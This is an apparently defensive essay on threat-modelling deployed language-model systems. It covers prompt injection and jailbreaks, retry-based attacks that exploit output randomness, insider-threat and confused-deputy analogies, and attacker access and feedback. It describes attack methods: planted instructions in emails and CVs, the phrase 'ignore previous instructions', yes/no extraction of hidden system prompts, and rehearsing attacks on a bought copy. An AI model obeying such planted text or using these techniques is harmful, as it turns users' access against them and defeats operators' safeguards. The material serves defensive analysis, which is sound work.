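# Threat models for deployed language model systems under repeated automated attack

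## What is being attacked, and how

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible token (a word or a piece of one) is to come next in a text. Companies build products on such models, such as chatbots, coding assistants, and programs that read and answer email. Anyone who can put text in front of one of these products can try to make it misbehave, and a script can repeat the attempt thousands of times at little cost. Security engineers prepare for this by writing a threat model, a statement of who may attack, what they want, what they can access, know and spend, and what counts as success for them. Without one, calling a product secure means very little, because almost any product can withstand only some attackers.

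### The parts of the system

Attackers usually face a language model system, which consists of the model, its instructions, tools, data access and filters, and the service that runs them. The developer writes the instructions, usually called the system prompt, and the service places them ahead of all other text. Through data access, the service fetches documents, web pages or database rows and adds them to the model's input. Tools are functions, such as searching the web or sending an email, that the service runs whenever the model's output calls them. If the service feeds the result back to the model and repeats the cycle until the task ends, the system is an agent. Filters, often smaller models known as classifiers, check inputs or outputs, or decide which actions may proceed. They are one kind of safeguard, which is any protection that a developer adds around the model.

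A test result applies to the whole system, which the model's name does not identify. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that Claude Fable 5.1, the form for general use, has extra safeguards against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains that Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model without those added classifiers. An attack that fails against Fable may well work against Mythos.

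A session is one continuous interaction in which the model's input includes what came before. For each reply, the service gives the model a single running text containing the system prompt, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies, fetched documents and tool results. The next session normally starts from the system prompt again, because the running text lasts only for the session and conversation does not change the model itself. Some systems add memory, which consists of notes that the service saves and inserts into later sessions. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, treats memory as an optional feature of agents in its catalogue of attacks on AI.

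### Instructions and data in one stream

Developers want the model to follow some parts of the running text and only draw information from others. The service therefore puts role markers around each part to show whether it comes from the developer, the user or a tool. The format of these markers varies by model. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026), a paper on generating synthetic data, lists the formats of five small open models. Most use special tags or brackets, but DeepSeek-7B-Chat uses only the words "User" and "Assistant", each followed by a colon.

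These markers are text in the same stream. Training makes the model likely to respect them, but nothing in the architecture enforces them. Older technologies had the same weakness and fixed it. Telephone networks once carried control tones on the same line as the voice, so a caller who whistled the right note could operate the switch. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) describes the fix, a redesign that moved the control signals to a separate channel. Databases were vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers now send the command and the field's contents separately, so the database never interprets the contents as a command.

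In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a language model does not distinguish instructions from data and only predicts the next token, so prompt injection may never be completely fixed. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them.

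In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that writing style can almost completely outweigh role markers in a model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role markers and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's activations, which marker surrounded a passage. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the trace that the marker leaves. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning. When that reasoning was correctly marked, the classifier gave an average probability of 85% that it was the model's reasoning. This probability was 83% with all markers removed and 85% with the entire conversation wrapped in user markers, when the probability of "user" was 2%.

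The gardening conversation ran on one open model, gpt-oss-20b, but Ye and colleagues found similar effects in others, and the effect correlates with real failures. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. A separate test, using attack texts that imitated a model's reasoning, gives better evidence of cause. When the researchers had the texts rephrased to remove the imitated style but keep the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%.

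Role markers are still useful. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls them good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary, which seems about right. Models also differ widely in how well they resist attack. In July 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reported results on a benchmark of 1,130 planted-text attacks. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol and 43.9% against the related model Luna. The ranking deserves some caution because Anthropic was testing its own product against competitors, with a fixed collection of attacks. The size of the spread is harder to dismiss, since success rates differed more than twentyfold among models that all take instructions and data in one stream. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting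 Prompt Injection*, sensibly concludes that prevention remains impossible in general, but that blocking in specific cases is getting much better.

### Why the same input gives different outputs

The model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and the service picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely token. At temperature zero the service always picks the most likely token, so identical inputs should give identical outputs.

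Deployed models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines, describes a test in which researchers asked a large open model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers vary because a service processes many customers' requests together in batches, and the batch size, which changes with the load, affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which is enough to change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

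Routines that always add in the same order made all 1,000 answers identical. The better of two versions slowed a test run from 26 seconds to 42, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) later reduced the average slowdown to about 34%.

A model may refuse a harmful request on one attempt and comply with it on another. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the temperature and the random seed. Depending on the model, the outcome switched between refusal, partial answer and full compliance for 18% to 28% of the requests. Much of the switching involved grey areas, especially requests for copyrighted text, and some of the switching at temperature zero was noise from the model that graded the answers. Because the tested models were small, the percentages are weak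 evidence about the best current ones.

Attackers can exploit the variation by trying again. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports a test of an agent running the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers planted text meant to make the agent carry out five malicious tasks, including running a hostile script and mailing out a login code. The average success rate was 57% on a single try and 80% when the testers repeated each attack 25 times. The model is old, and these attacks would succeed far less often on newer ones, but an attacker still gains from repetition wherever the output varies. Removing the randomness would help less than expected, because changing one word of the attack creates a new input that might succeed.

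### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text, placed in material a model reads, that makes the model act against its user or operator. In the usual, indirect form, a third party plants the text in something the system will fetch, such as a web page or an email. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in his CV telling the recruiter's scoring model to approve him. In the direct form, the user types the overriding instructions, for instance to make a company's chatbot reveal its confidential system prompt. Anthropic's system card uses "prompt injection" only for the indirect form, which is a useful distinction because only that form involves a stranger attacking through someone else's session.

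A jailbreak is an input that lets a user get help a model was built to refuse. Willison (2024), who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that people keep using it when they mean jailbreaking. By his test, quoted in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if someone has joined untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt. Jailbreaking instead targets the safety filters built into the model.

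Jailbreaks and prompt injection overlap in technique. A jailbreak typed into a product with a system prompt combines trusted and untrusted text, as prompt injection does, and NIST notes that planted text can use jailbreaking methods. The two are easier to distinguish by who attacks and who is harmed. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker and the harm falls mostly on people outside the conversation, whereas in indirect prompt injection the attacker is a third party and the user is often the one harmed.

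Prompt injection and jailbreaking share techniques, but they differ in who reports them, how operators can respond, and what the model has to decide. A user whose assistant has mailed her files to a stranger has every reason to report it, while a user who has obtained a forbidden answer will keep quiet. An operator can close a jailbreaker's account, but the author of a malicious email may not have one. Sending a file to an outside address is fine if the mailbox's owner asked for it but harmful if the instruction came from an incoming email, so the model has to determine where the request came from. When the request is for instructions for a weapon, the model can usually decide from the content alone.

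### Two example systems

The first example is an email assistant that can read a user's mailbox and send messages on her behalf. The attacker is anyone who can get an email into that mailbox. He wants to obtain private messages or files, or to have a message sent in her name. He puts his text in the body of an email or in an attachment, and the model reads it when the user asks for something ordinary, such as a summary of the morning's mail. The attack succeeds if the assistant sends him private material or takes some other action she didn't request.

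In June 2025 the firm Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot retrieve a company's internal files and send them to an outside server. According to ByteByteGo's *LLM Security Basics*, the user did not have to open the email, and its text got past a classifier that Microsoft had built to catch such attacks. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability within days and reported that no customers were affected.

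The other system is a public chatbot, such as Claude Fable 5.1, that must refuse certain dangerous requests, such as help with a biological weapon or with breaking into computer networks. The attacker is a user who sends text through the chat box and wants the answer itself. Success is harder to define than for the email assistant, where the test is whether a file left the mailbox. A chatbot may give half an answer, or a complete one that is wrong, so the threat model needs a threshold for how much usable help counts as a breach.

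### Counting attacks

An attempt is one attack input that the system receives and answers. An attack email doesn't count as an attempt until the system processes it. If a hundred assistants process the same poisoned web page, that counts as a hundred attempts.

The attack success rate is the share of either attempts or test scenarios in which the attacker succeeds, and the two versions can differ widely for the same test. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 with an automated attacker that made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. With the model's extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, or about 45 out of 8,000. These successes were spread over 13 scenarios, so the attacker got through at least once in about a third of the scenarios. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added a filter to another model, Claude Mythos 5, the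 share of successful attempts fell slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of breached scenarios rose from 8 to 11, though the rise may be due to chance.

Anthropic calls the threat model behind these figures deliberately permissive. The attacker could tune attacks on the test scenarios themselves and retry repeatedly, whereas real attackers usually know less about the target and risk detection with each retry. Whether attackers face these limits against a particular email assistant or chatbot depends on the deployment, and the analysis has to establish three facts about it.

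A threat model must specify how many attempts the attacker's resources and the service's limits allow. It must also specify what information the model and the attacker each keep between attempts. Unlike a human clerk, who would remember yesterday's strange request, a model in a new session has no record of it unless the system supplies one. The attacker's script, however, can log every reply it receives. Finally, the threat model must specify whether a successful attack affects only a single mailbox or answer, or whether the same text then works on every other copy of the system.

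## What carries over from the analysis of human insiders

Long before language models existed, organisations developed practices for dealing with trusted staff who misuse their access. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, propose applying those practices to AI. Martin once headed the British government's authority on personnel security, and Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and they note that the definition works equally well with "entity" in place of "person". The email assistant nominally fits this definition, since it has legitimate access to a mailbox and one hostile email can make it use that access against the owner. The protective measures may not work for AI, however, because many of them assume an insider who remembers past events and could lose a job.

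### How organisations protect themselves against people

Martin and Mercer sort the measures into three groups. Pre-trust measures apply before a person gets access. The main one is vetting, in which the employer checks identity, work history and criminal record. In-trust measures, such as access controls and monitoring, apply afterwards. Foundations are general capabilities, like governance and risk management, that support the other two groups.

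Vetting alone is not enough because people change. The UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) starts from this premise in its *Ongoing Personnel Security guidance*, and NPSA's *Personnel Security* describes insiders who had no malicious intent when they joined. Martin and Mercer say that most known insiders turned harmful only after joining.

Least privilege means giving people access only to what their jobs require. The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, a handbook from the CERT researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, mentions thefts by salespeople who had unneeded access to products still in development. Access also tends to accumulate when employees change jobs, because organisations grant the new permissions and forget to revoke the old ones. Security people call this privilege creep.

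Separation of duties divides a task so that nobody can complete it alone. For example, a bank may require two officials to sign a large cashier's cheque. Part of the benefit is psychological, since people are less likely to act maliciously if they first have to recruit a colleague. Some still do, and the guide describes a clerk at a motor vehicles department who, with three accomplices, issued more than 1,000 fraudulent driving licences over five years. It also warns that staff can easily get round a separation that exists only as a written policy.

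Organisations also rely on colleagues noticing odd behaviour and on audits, which check records of what people did. The guide recommends establishing a baseline of normal activity and investigating departures from it. One of its cases shows how this can fail. A financial analyst's employer noticed that he came to the office every Sunday and thought he was hardworking. On each visit he copied 20,000 mortgage applicants' records to a flash drive, and he took and sold more than two million records in two years.

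Deterrence, finally, works on intentions. Organisations let it be known that they monitor staff, so that a would-be insider expects to get caught.

The analysis of human insiders has less evidence behind it than its official standing suggests. Martin and Mercer, who are sympathetic to the field, call it immature compared with cyber security and say that many of its practices have little empirical support. So if a measure doesn't carry over to AI, the loss may be smaller than it seems.

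Official insider guidance has barely begun to address AI agents as insiders. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) revised its insider threat guide in September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) notes that this material omits AI agents as insiders, and quotes security executives who consider that gap more urgent than AI-driven manipulation. The gap is real, although some of these executives sell products for managing access and so have an interest in calling it urgent.

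### A manipulated model is a particular kind of insider

One of those executives, Morey Haber of BeyondTrust, divides insider incidents into malicious, negligent and compromised. A model that follows instructions planted by a stranger is closest to the compromised case, in which an outsider uses someone else's legitimate access.

Martin and Mercer describe insiders by intentionality, external influence, covertness, timing, access and competence. In prompt injection, an outsider supplies the harmful intention. The threat begins when the model reads the attacker's text and normally ends with the session, unless the system has saved something to memory. The attacker may disguise the text, but the model is not hiding a long-standing disloyalty, as a spy would be. A model pursuing its own aims would need a separate analysis, because it could cause harm and hide it with no outsider involved.

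Much of the vetting used for human insiders serves no purpose for a language model. Martin and Mercer list psychometric tests among the possible checks on an AI system, but concede that research on the personalities of models has given patchy results. An analyst worried about manipulation can skip these tests and measure how often hostile text manipulates the model.

### Where a clerk and a model differ

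Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, imagine a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. No worker would comply. A cleverer thief might bring a camera crew and claim to be filming a commercial, or dress as a bank manager collecting the night's takings, but Schneier and Raghavan think even these ruses are unlikely to work.

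A thief who tries to trick an employee can attempt only a few ruses, because each one takes preparation and shows his face to someone who may call the police. An attacker with a script avoids both problems, and a refusal barely sets him back unless the service penalizes failed attempts. An analysis of human insiders can reasonably stop at how likely an employee is to give in when approached. For a model, the analyst also needs the attempt budget, the number of attempts an attacker can make before he gives up or the service stops him, because a slim chance repeated thousands of times may become a near certainty.

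Repeated attacks are a greater threat when the defender can't remember earlier attempts. People remember who has helped them and who has cheated them, and Schneier and Raghavan count this among the main human defences. A worker who turned away a fake auditor on Monday will be wary on Tuesday, and will probably have told the next shift. A fresh-session defender, meaning a model with no such memory, responds to Tuesday's auditor as if he were the first. The threat model should therefore not assume that suspicion grows with repeated attempts unless some component of the service keeps a record across sessions and the service acts on it.

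Forgetting does help against slow frauds, which are common against people. In the "pig-butchering" scams that Schneier and Raghavan mention, the fraudster slowly builds trust online before he goes for the money. He can't build trust across sessions with a model that starts afresh each time, although he can try within one long session, and a product with memory may let him carry something over. Unlike an employer with a deceived clerk, the operator can also discard a session that has gone wrong. According to the essay, Willison clears the context when a model gets onto the wrong track instead of trying to talk it back.

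The two-person rule in banks depends on clerks differing from one another, so that a story that fools one may not fool the next. Two copies of a model have identical weights and often identical instructions, so a text that works on one will probably work on the other, although randomness in their outputs can produce different results. Asking a second copy to approve the first one's actions therefore adds much less protection than asking a second bank official. The copies also lack a clerk's reluctance to recruit an accomplice.

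Martin and Mercer more usefully suggest having models from different vendors check each other's outputs, much as human colleagues might notice misconduct. This helps to the extent that the models fail on different inputs. An analyst can test this by running the same attacks against both models, and until someone has done so, the second model shouldn't be counted as an independent check. A checker that reads the attacker's text can also be attacked through that text.

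Deterrence carries over badly. Martin and Mercer's list of measures for AI insiders includes sanctions, with decommissioning as the example. But switching off a manipulated model punishes nobody, and they think it unlikely that a current model would turn hostile because it was about to be decommissioned. If the threat of removal doesn't provoke a model, there is little reason to expect it to restrain one. Decommissioning is better described as a repair. They also suggest persuading outsiders that the organisation will thwart and expose any attempt at manipulation, which is more useful. An analyst should count this as a deterrent only where the operator can identify the attacker and the attacker has something to lose. A chatbot user with a paid account in his own name may meet both conditions, but the sender of an anonymous email probably doesn't.

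Log reviews protect less data when an attack is fast. The Sunday analyst needed two years of weekly visits to take two million records, so even a monthly review could have stopped him with most of the data still safe. A model with access to the same database could send out a large part of it between two reviews. Organisations deploy AI because it handles large volumes quickly, as Martin and Mercer observe, and they tend to grant it broad access for the same reason. A threat modeller has to compare the time needed to notice an attack with the time needed to complete it. Where the attack is faster, safeguards have to apply before an action takes effect, for instance by limiting how many records can leave in an hour or by holding large transfers until a person approves them.

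Common sense about context is the hardest thing to replace. In their essay, Schneier and Raghavan describe three layers of human defence: instincts about what is normal and what is risky, norms learnt from dealing with others, and workplace training in procedures and approvals. People weigh what they see against who is asking and what their role permits. When something feels off, they also stop and reconsider, or ask the boss, which Schneier and Raghavan call an interruption reflex.

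On this account, models reduce all of these layers to similarity between texts. Developers have also trained them to answer when they should express doubt, and to please the person asking. The essay repeats a story about a Taco Bell ordering system that crashed after a customer ordered 18,000 cups of water, an order a human worker would have laughed at.

The contrast overstates people's resistance to manipulation a little. The essay's evidence is anecdotal, and one of its anecdotes is a counterexample. For years, a man telephoned fast-food restaurants pretending to be a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search their employees. Models have also improved. Planted text rarely succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's tests, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that models fall for tricks that wouldn't fool a third-grader, though the claim may still hold for weaker models.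 The point about interruption still applies, because even a more resistant model needs somewhere to send doubtful cases.

The analyst has to write down rules that an employer normally leaves unsaid. A bank doesn't need to tell its clerks that a customer's letter can't authorise a payment from another customer's account. For an email assistant, someone has to decide which actions a message may never trigger and which must wait for the user. Schneier and Raghavan recommend that a drive-through agent handle only food orders and pass everything else to a manager. They also say that agents can have only two of speed, intelligence and security, though they assert this more than they demonstrate it. Narrowing the task is sound advice either way, because it leaves fewer situations that call for judgement.

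### Where the defender is better off

A developer can offer a model the equivalent of a thousand different bribes to see which ones it takes, which no employer can do with a job applicant. Martin and Mercer suggest that a full evaluation of a model might take only a day with enough resources, whereas reliably judging a person's trustworthiness takes much longer.

The test has to put the model in the actual situation. Schneier and Raghavan point out that a chatbot will say no if someone describes the drive-through and asks whether the worker should hand over the money. Like a job interview, that question reveals little about what the same model does when it runs the ordering system and a customer makes the demand. Results also go out of date. A vendor can change part of a product without telling its users, and Martin and Mercer warn that upgrades may receive less scrutiny than the first deployment.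 An updated model is like an employee whose circumstances have changed, except that the operator can repeat all the tests. Attackers who can buy access to the same product can also test their attacks on it.

Another advantage is that the operator of a language model system can keep the exact text of the model's inputs and outputs, whereas a manager investigating a deceived clerk has to rely on what the clerk remembers of the conversation. David C advises logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including full inputs and outputs and every tool call. He expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal the attack early.

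Baselines of normal behaviour should be easier to establish as well. The CERT guide says that a separate baseline for every employee may cost too much, and that a baseline recorded while an insider is already stealing will include the theft as normal behaviour. Sessions of one email assistant all involve much the same job, so an operator can pool thousands of them into a single baseline. The operator can also record a baseline while running the assistant on mail known to be harmless. Privacy remains a difficulty, as it does with staff, because the assistant's logs contain its users' correspondence.

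The defender's third advantage is that one correction reaches every copy. A bank that discovers a new fraud has to retrain all its clerks, and some will forget, whereas the operator of a chatbot can change its instructions or filters once. The benefit depends on the correction. A new filter may stop one attack, but David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases because attackers can always rephrase. Removing a permission that the attack needed is a stronger fix because attackers can't restore the permission by rephrasing.

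### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* traces the idea of a confused deputy to an incident at Tymshare, which rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates users' code into a form the machine can run, and users could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about its own use, so Tymshare gave it permission to write in the system directory that held the statistics file. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user learnt the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for his debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

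The user had no right to access that file, and the compiler's code contained no obvious mistake. Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a given action. Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon turned out to need more than two.

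Hardy's preferred remedy is the capability, an object that both identifies a resource and gives permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file. The user would give it another for his output file, and he could only give it capabilities he had. The trick with the billing file would then fail, because knowing a file's name would no longer be enough to access it.

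The email assistant has the same problem. It has the user's authority to read her mail and send messages, and a stranger's text influences how it uses that authority. Governments have adopted the comparison for AI agents. Palindrome Technologies' *Five Eyes Aligned Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Services* summarises official advice that a confused deputy arises when someone manipulates a trusted agent with too many permissions.

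Hardy's remedy only partly solves the problem for a language model. The compiler wrote debugging output where the user told it to, and the fault was that it used its own permission instead of the user's. It did not choose its actions based on persuasive text, as a language model can. If an assistant properly holds one capability to read the mailbox and another to send to any address, a hostile email can still induce it to use both in turn, and each use will look authorised. David C's phrase "inherently confusable deputy" reflects this difference, since developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy.

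He therefore recommends limiting the damage with rules outside the model, and passes on one from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant summarising a stranger's email then couldn't send the user's files, because the stranger has no right to send them. The rule is attractively simple, but following it makes the assistant less useful, since people want one that reads a message and then acts on it.

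For prompt injection, the confused deputy is a better comparison than the human insider. It requires no theory of motive, and it focuses the analysis on the combination of outside text and privileged tools, which the developer can change. The analyst can then ask what a stranger could do with the language model's tools, which is easier to answer than the question the insider comparison raises, whether the model is trustworthy.

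The confused deputy fits jailbreaks less well. A user who talks a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon gets what he wants from the model's own output, not through its access to a file or an account, so reducing the chatbot's privileges to the user's wouldn't withhold it. A gullible clerk who gives away secrets is a closer match, and the operator has to rely on the model's refusals and on checking what leaves the system. Hardy's story also doesn't account for repeated attempts, because the compiler would have overwritten the bills every time, whereas a language model's response varies.

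### Which insider measures to use

Measures that don't depend on anyone's state of mind carry over best. In another of the CERT guide's cases, a programmer planted code that deleted or altered 50,000 financial records, and backups restored them. The backups would have worked equally well if a manipulated agent had caused the damage. Martin and Mercer apply most of the in-trust measures to AI with little change, but the choice of which measures to carry over should be stricter for a model that outsiders manipulate.

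| Measure for human insiders | Verdict | What it becomes for a manipulated model |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting before access | Adapt | Attack tests on the complete system, repeated after every change to the model, instructions or tools |
| Checks on character and loyalty | Drop | An outsider supplies the intention, so measured resistance to attack matters more |
| Least privilege | Keep | Permissions fitted to the current task, and reduced while the model processes untrusted text |
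| Separation of duties | Adapt | Approval by a person or a fixed rule; a second copy of the model does not count as a second person |
| Colleagues' suspicion | Adapt | A record across sessions, with a component or a person that acts on it |
| Asking a supervisor | Adapt | Written rules, enforced outside the model, for which actions must wait for a person |
| Deterrence | Adapt | Aimed at outside attackers, and counted only where the operator can identify them and they have something to lose |
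| Sanctions against the insider | Drop | Switching off or replacing the model is a repair |
| Audit and baselines | Keep | Full logs and pooled baselines, with automatic checks fast enough to interrupt an attack |
| Controls on data leaving | Keep | Limits on recipients and volume, applied before anything is sent |
| Staff training | Adapt | One update for all copies, plus training for the people who configure and use the system |
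| Backup and recovery | Keep | Unchanged, with backups that the model cannot alter |

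## Describe the attacker, the way in and the feedback

An analyst needs a written description of the attacker before choosing among these measures. Writing it takes five steps: listing the text that reaches the model, listing what the model can do, defining what counts as a successful attack, describing what the attacker knows and sees, and estimating what the attacker can spend. The document should open with the product's version, settings and date, because vendors often update models without announcing it, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*.

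### The text that comes in

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows one request through a typical application, and its stages make a good checklist of places where an attack can enter. Hostile text can arrive in the user's message, a retrieved document, saved memory or a tool's output. It can also arrive in the list of available tools, because the model reads descriptions that the tools' suppliers wrote. Images that contain writing and the description fields of files can carry it too.

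For each source, the analyst records who can write to it and how they can change it. In *IterInject* (2026), the attacker replaces the entire content of one source, such as an email body. The owner of a web page has this kind of access to the page. In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), the attacker can only insert text at a designated place, and can't edit, delete or reorder what is already there, like someone who comments on a web page.

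More people can write to some input sources than the operator expects. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), an article for the security firm NCC Group, gives the example of a model that summarises forum threads, where anyone who posts in a thread can influence the summary other people receive. Saved memory has a similar problem, because notes from a session in which the model read hostile text may carry that text into later sessions.

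### What the model can read, change and send

The second list should show the permissions the model actually has, which may exceed what its task needs. nccdavid recommends treating the model as a potential attacker and denying it anything an attacker shouldn't have. In one of his examples, a model that compares financial records can read several customers' data at once, so a customer who manipulates it can see other customers' data, which the ordinary interface would prevent.

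That advice works better as a way of finding dangerous combinations than as a strict rule, which would rule out the email assistant because it needs access to the mailbox. Anthropic considers prompt injection especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and act for the user, because the attacker then has something to steal and a way to get it out. The analyst should also look for indirect ways to get data out. For example, an assistant that can only fetch web pages can still leak data by putting it in the address it requests.

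### An exact test for success

A goal such as "misuse the assistant" is too vague to test. For an agent, the best tests check what happened outside the model. AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, runs a small program after each attack to check whether the agent sent the email or transferred the money. *AgentSecBench* (2026) counts a success when the model reveals a planted secret, outputs a specified token or selects a forbidden action.

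A second model's opinion is a poor substitute for checking whether an attack succeeded. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) had a model judge from an agent's first response whether the agent intended to obey the planted text, and compared the verdicts with AgentDojo's checks. The judge missed no successful attacks, but only 29% of the successes it reported against GPT-5 were real. Using it as the success test would therefore have counted more than three times as many breaches of GPT-5 as occurred. The paper used the judge to guide the search for better attacks, which it could do despite these errors.

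Rando and colleagues say that many automatic judges of chatbot attacks classify any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if the answer is harmless, and that non-experts struggle to tell whether bomb instructions would work. The threshold for a breach should therefore refer to an expert-written list of the information the chatbot must withhold.

Researchers sometimes cannot check an answer. *Just Ask* (2026), which studies the extraction of secret system prompts, accepts an extraction when repeated attempts and different methods return consistent text. Consistency is reasonable evidence for an outsider, though a model could also give the same wrong text every time. The operator has the real prompt and can compare the extracted text with it.

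### Levels of access

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines three levels of access. With full access, the attacker has the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and can calculate how a small change to the input would change the output. With output scores, the attacker can send inputs and see the probability of each possible output. With text only, the attacker sees only the model's answer. Anyone who downloads an open model has full access to it, while users of a public chatbot normally get text only.

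More access doesn't reliably produce a stronger attack. Hofer and colleagues compared two methods on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. GCG used full access to the model to replace tokens in the attack text, guided by their calculated effect on the output. TAP, which needed only text, used another model to write attacks in ordinary language, read the agent's replies and tool calls, and revise the attacks. TAP succeeded in about 45% of test cases and GCG in 24%. In a further test, choosing GCG's replacements at random worked about as well as calculating them. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 78 papers, finds that research on prompt injection has shifted from full-access attacks to text-only ones.

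### What the attacker learns from each attempt

TAP depends on feedback, meaning whatever an attempt reveals to the attacker. How fast the attacker improves depends as much on feedback as on access, so a threat model should specify both.

After each attempt, the attacker in *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) learns whether the attack worked and receives a transcript of the agent's tool calls and visible replies. A model then diagnoses any failure, for instance that the agent treated the planted text as data and ignored it, or flagged it as out of place, and the attacker rewrites the attack accordingly. Against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, a stock attack succeeded in 10% of AgentDojo scenarios. Revising it this way raised the figure to 68%, although hundreds of extra attempts also contributed. Against the more resistant Claude Haiku 5.5, the same process raised the figure only from 4%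 to 6%.

Output scores help an attacker because they reveal progress that the final answer hides. *JevBreak* (2026) examines systems that sort material, for example by deciding whether a comment is toxic, and return a probability for each option. Operators want the probabilities to set a threshold. Suppose an attacker changes a phrase and the filter's estimate that the message is an attack falls from 99% to 90%. The filter still blocks the message, but the attacker now knows that the change helped.

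An attacker can extract a model's hidden instructions even when each response gives only a yes or no. nccdavid imagines a service that tells users only whether their joke is funny. An attacker could instruct the model to answer "funny" if its hidden instructions begin with a letter from the first half of the alphabet. Each answer halves the possibilities, so five answers identify any letter, and a script can repeat the process for the rest of the text. The model will sometimes answer wrongly, but the attacker can correct errors by asking again.

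Timing is another signal. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) separates an attacker who sees which tool calls the system allows from one who also sees when each step happens. The threat model should list error messages too, because an attacker who learns that an input filter blocked the request knows which safeguard to work on.

### Three attackers

An attacker who uses a chatbot can read every reply. A refusal may show which part of the request triggered it, and a partial answer shows that the attacker is getting closer. *Just Ask* describes such an attacker, who starts with no knowledge of the model or its defences and can send many queries, subject to rate limits and cost.

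Someone who plants text on a web page is in a much worse position. He doesn't know the system prompt or what the user will ask. In *IterInject* he can watch the agent's visible outputs, which is more than a stranger could usually see. Usually he learns something only if the attack succeeds and sends him a result, such as a stolen file. If nothing arrives, he can't tell whether the agent resisted, a filter removed the text, or no agent ever read the page, so he can't learn from the failure. He may still get many attempts because, as Anthropic notes, one text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it.

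The attacker can remove most of that handicap by rehearsing. He buys the same email assistant, fills a mailbox with invented messages and attacks his own copy until an attack works. He then sends the finished text to the victim, whose employer sees only one email. The vendor could in principle notice the practice sessions, since they run on its service.

The closest evidence on how well rehearsed attacks carry over comes from Hofer and colleagues, who compared attacks tuned to the exact task and data with attacks tuned on a set of sample tasks. Against GPT-5 the success rates were 4.5% and 4.7%, so not knowing the user's exact request made almost no difference. But the attacks tuned on samples never worked in the travel tasks, which the researchers had left out of the sample set. The figures are rough because they come from only 80 pairs of tasks, but they suggest that a copy doing the same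 kind of job is good enough for rehearsal. Rehearsing on a different model works poorly, at least for GCG, whose attacks on Qwen3-4B worked less than 2% of the time when the researchers reused them on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The threat model therefore needs separate budgets for practice attempts and live attempts. Money and the vendor's account checks limit practice attempts, while the risk of being noticed limits live ones. A vendor that sells to anyone should assume that attackers have already practiced. If a company uses its own private tools and instructions, its system is harder to copy, and its analyst can reasonably assume that attackers practiced on a less accurate copy.

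### How strong an attacker to assume

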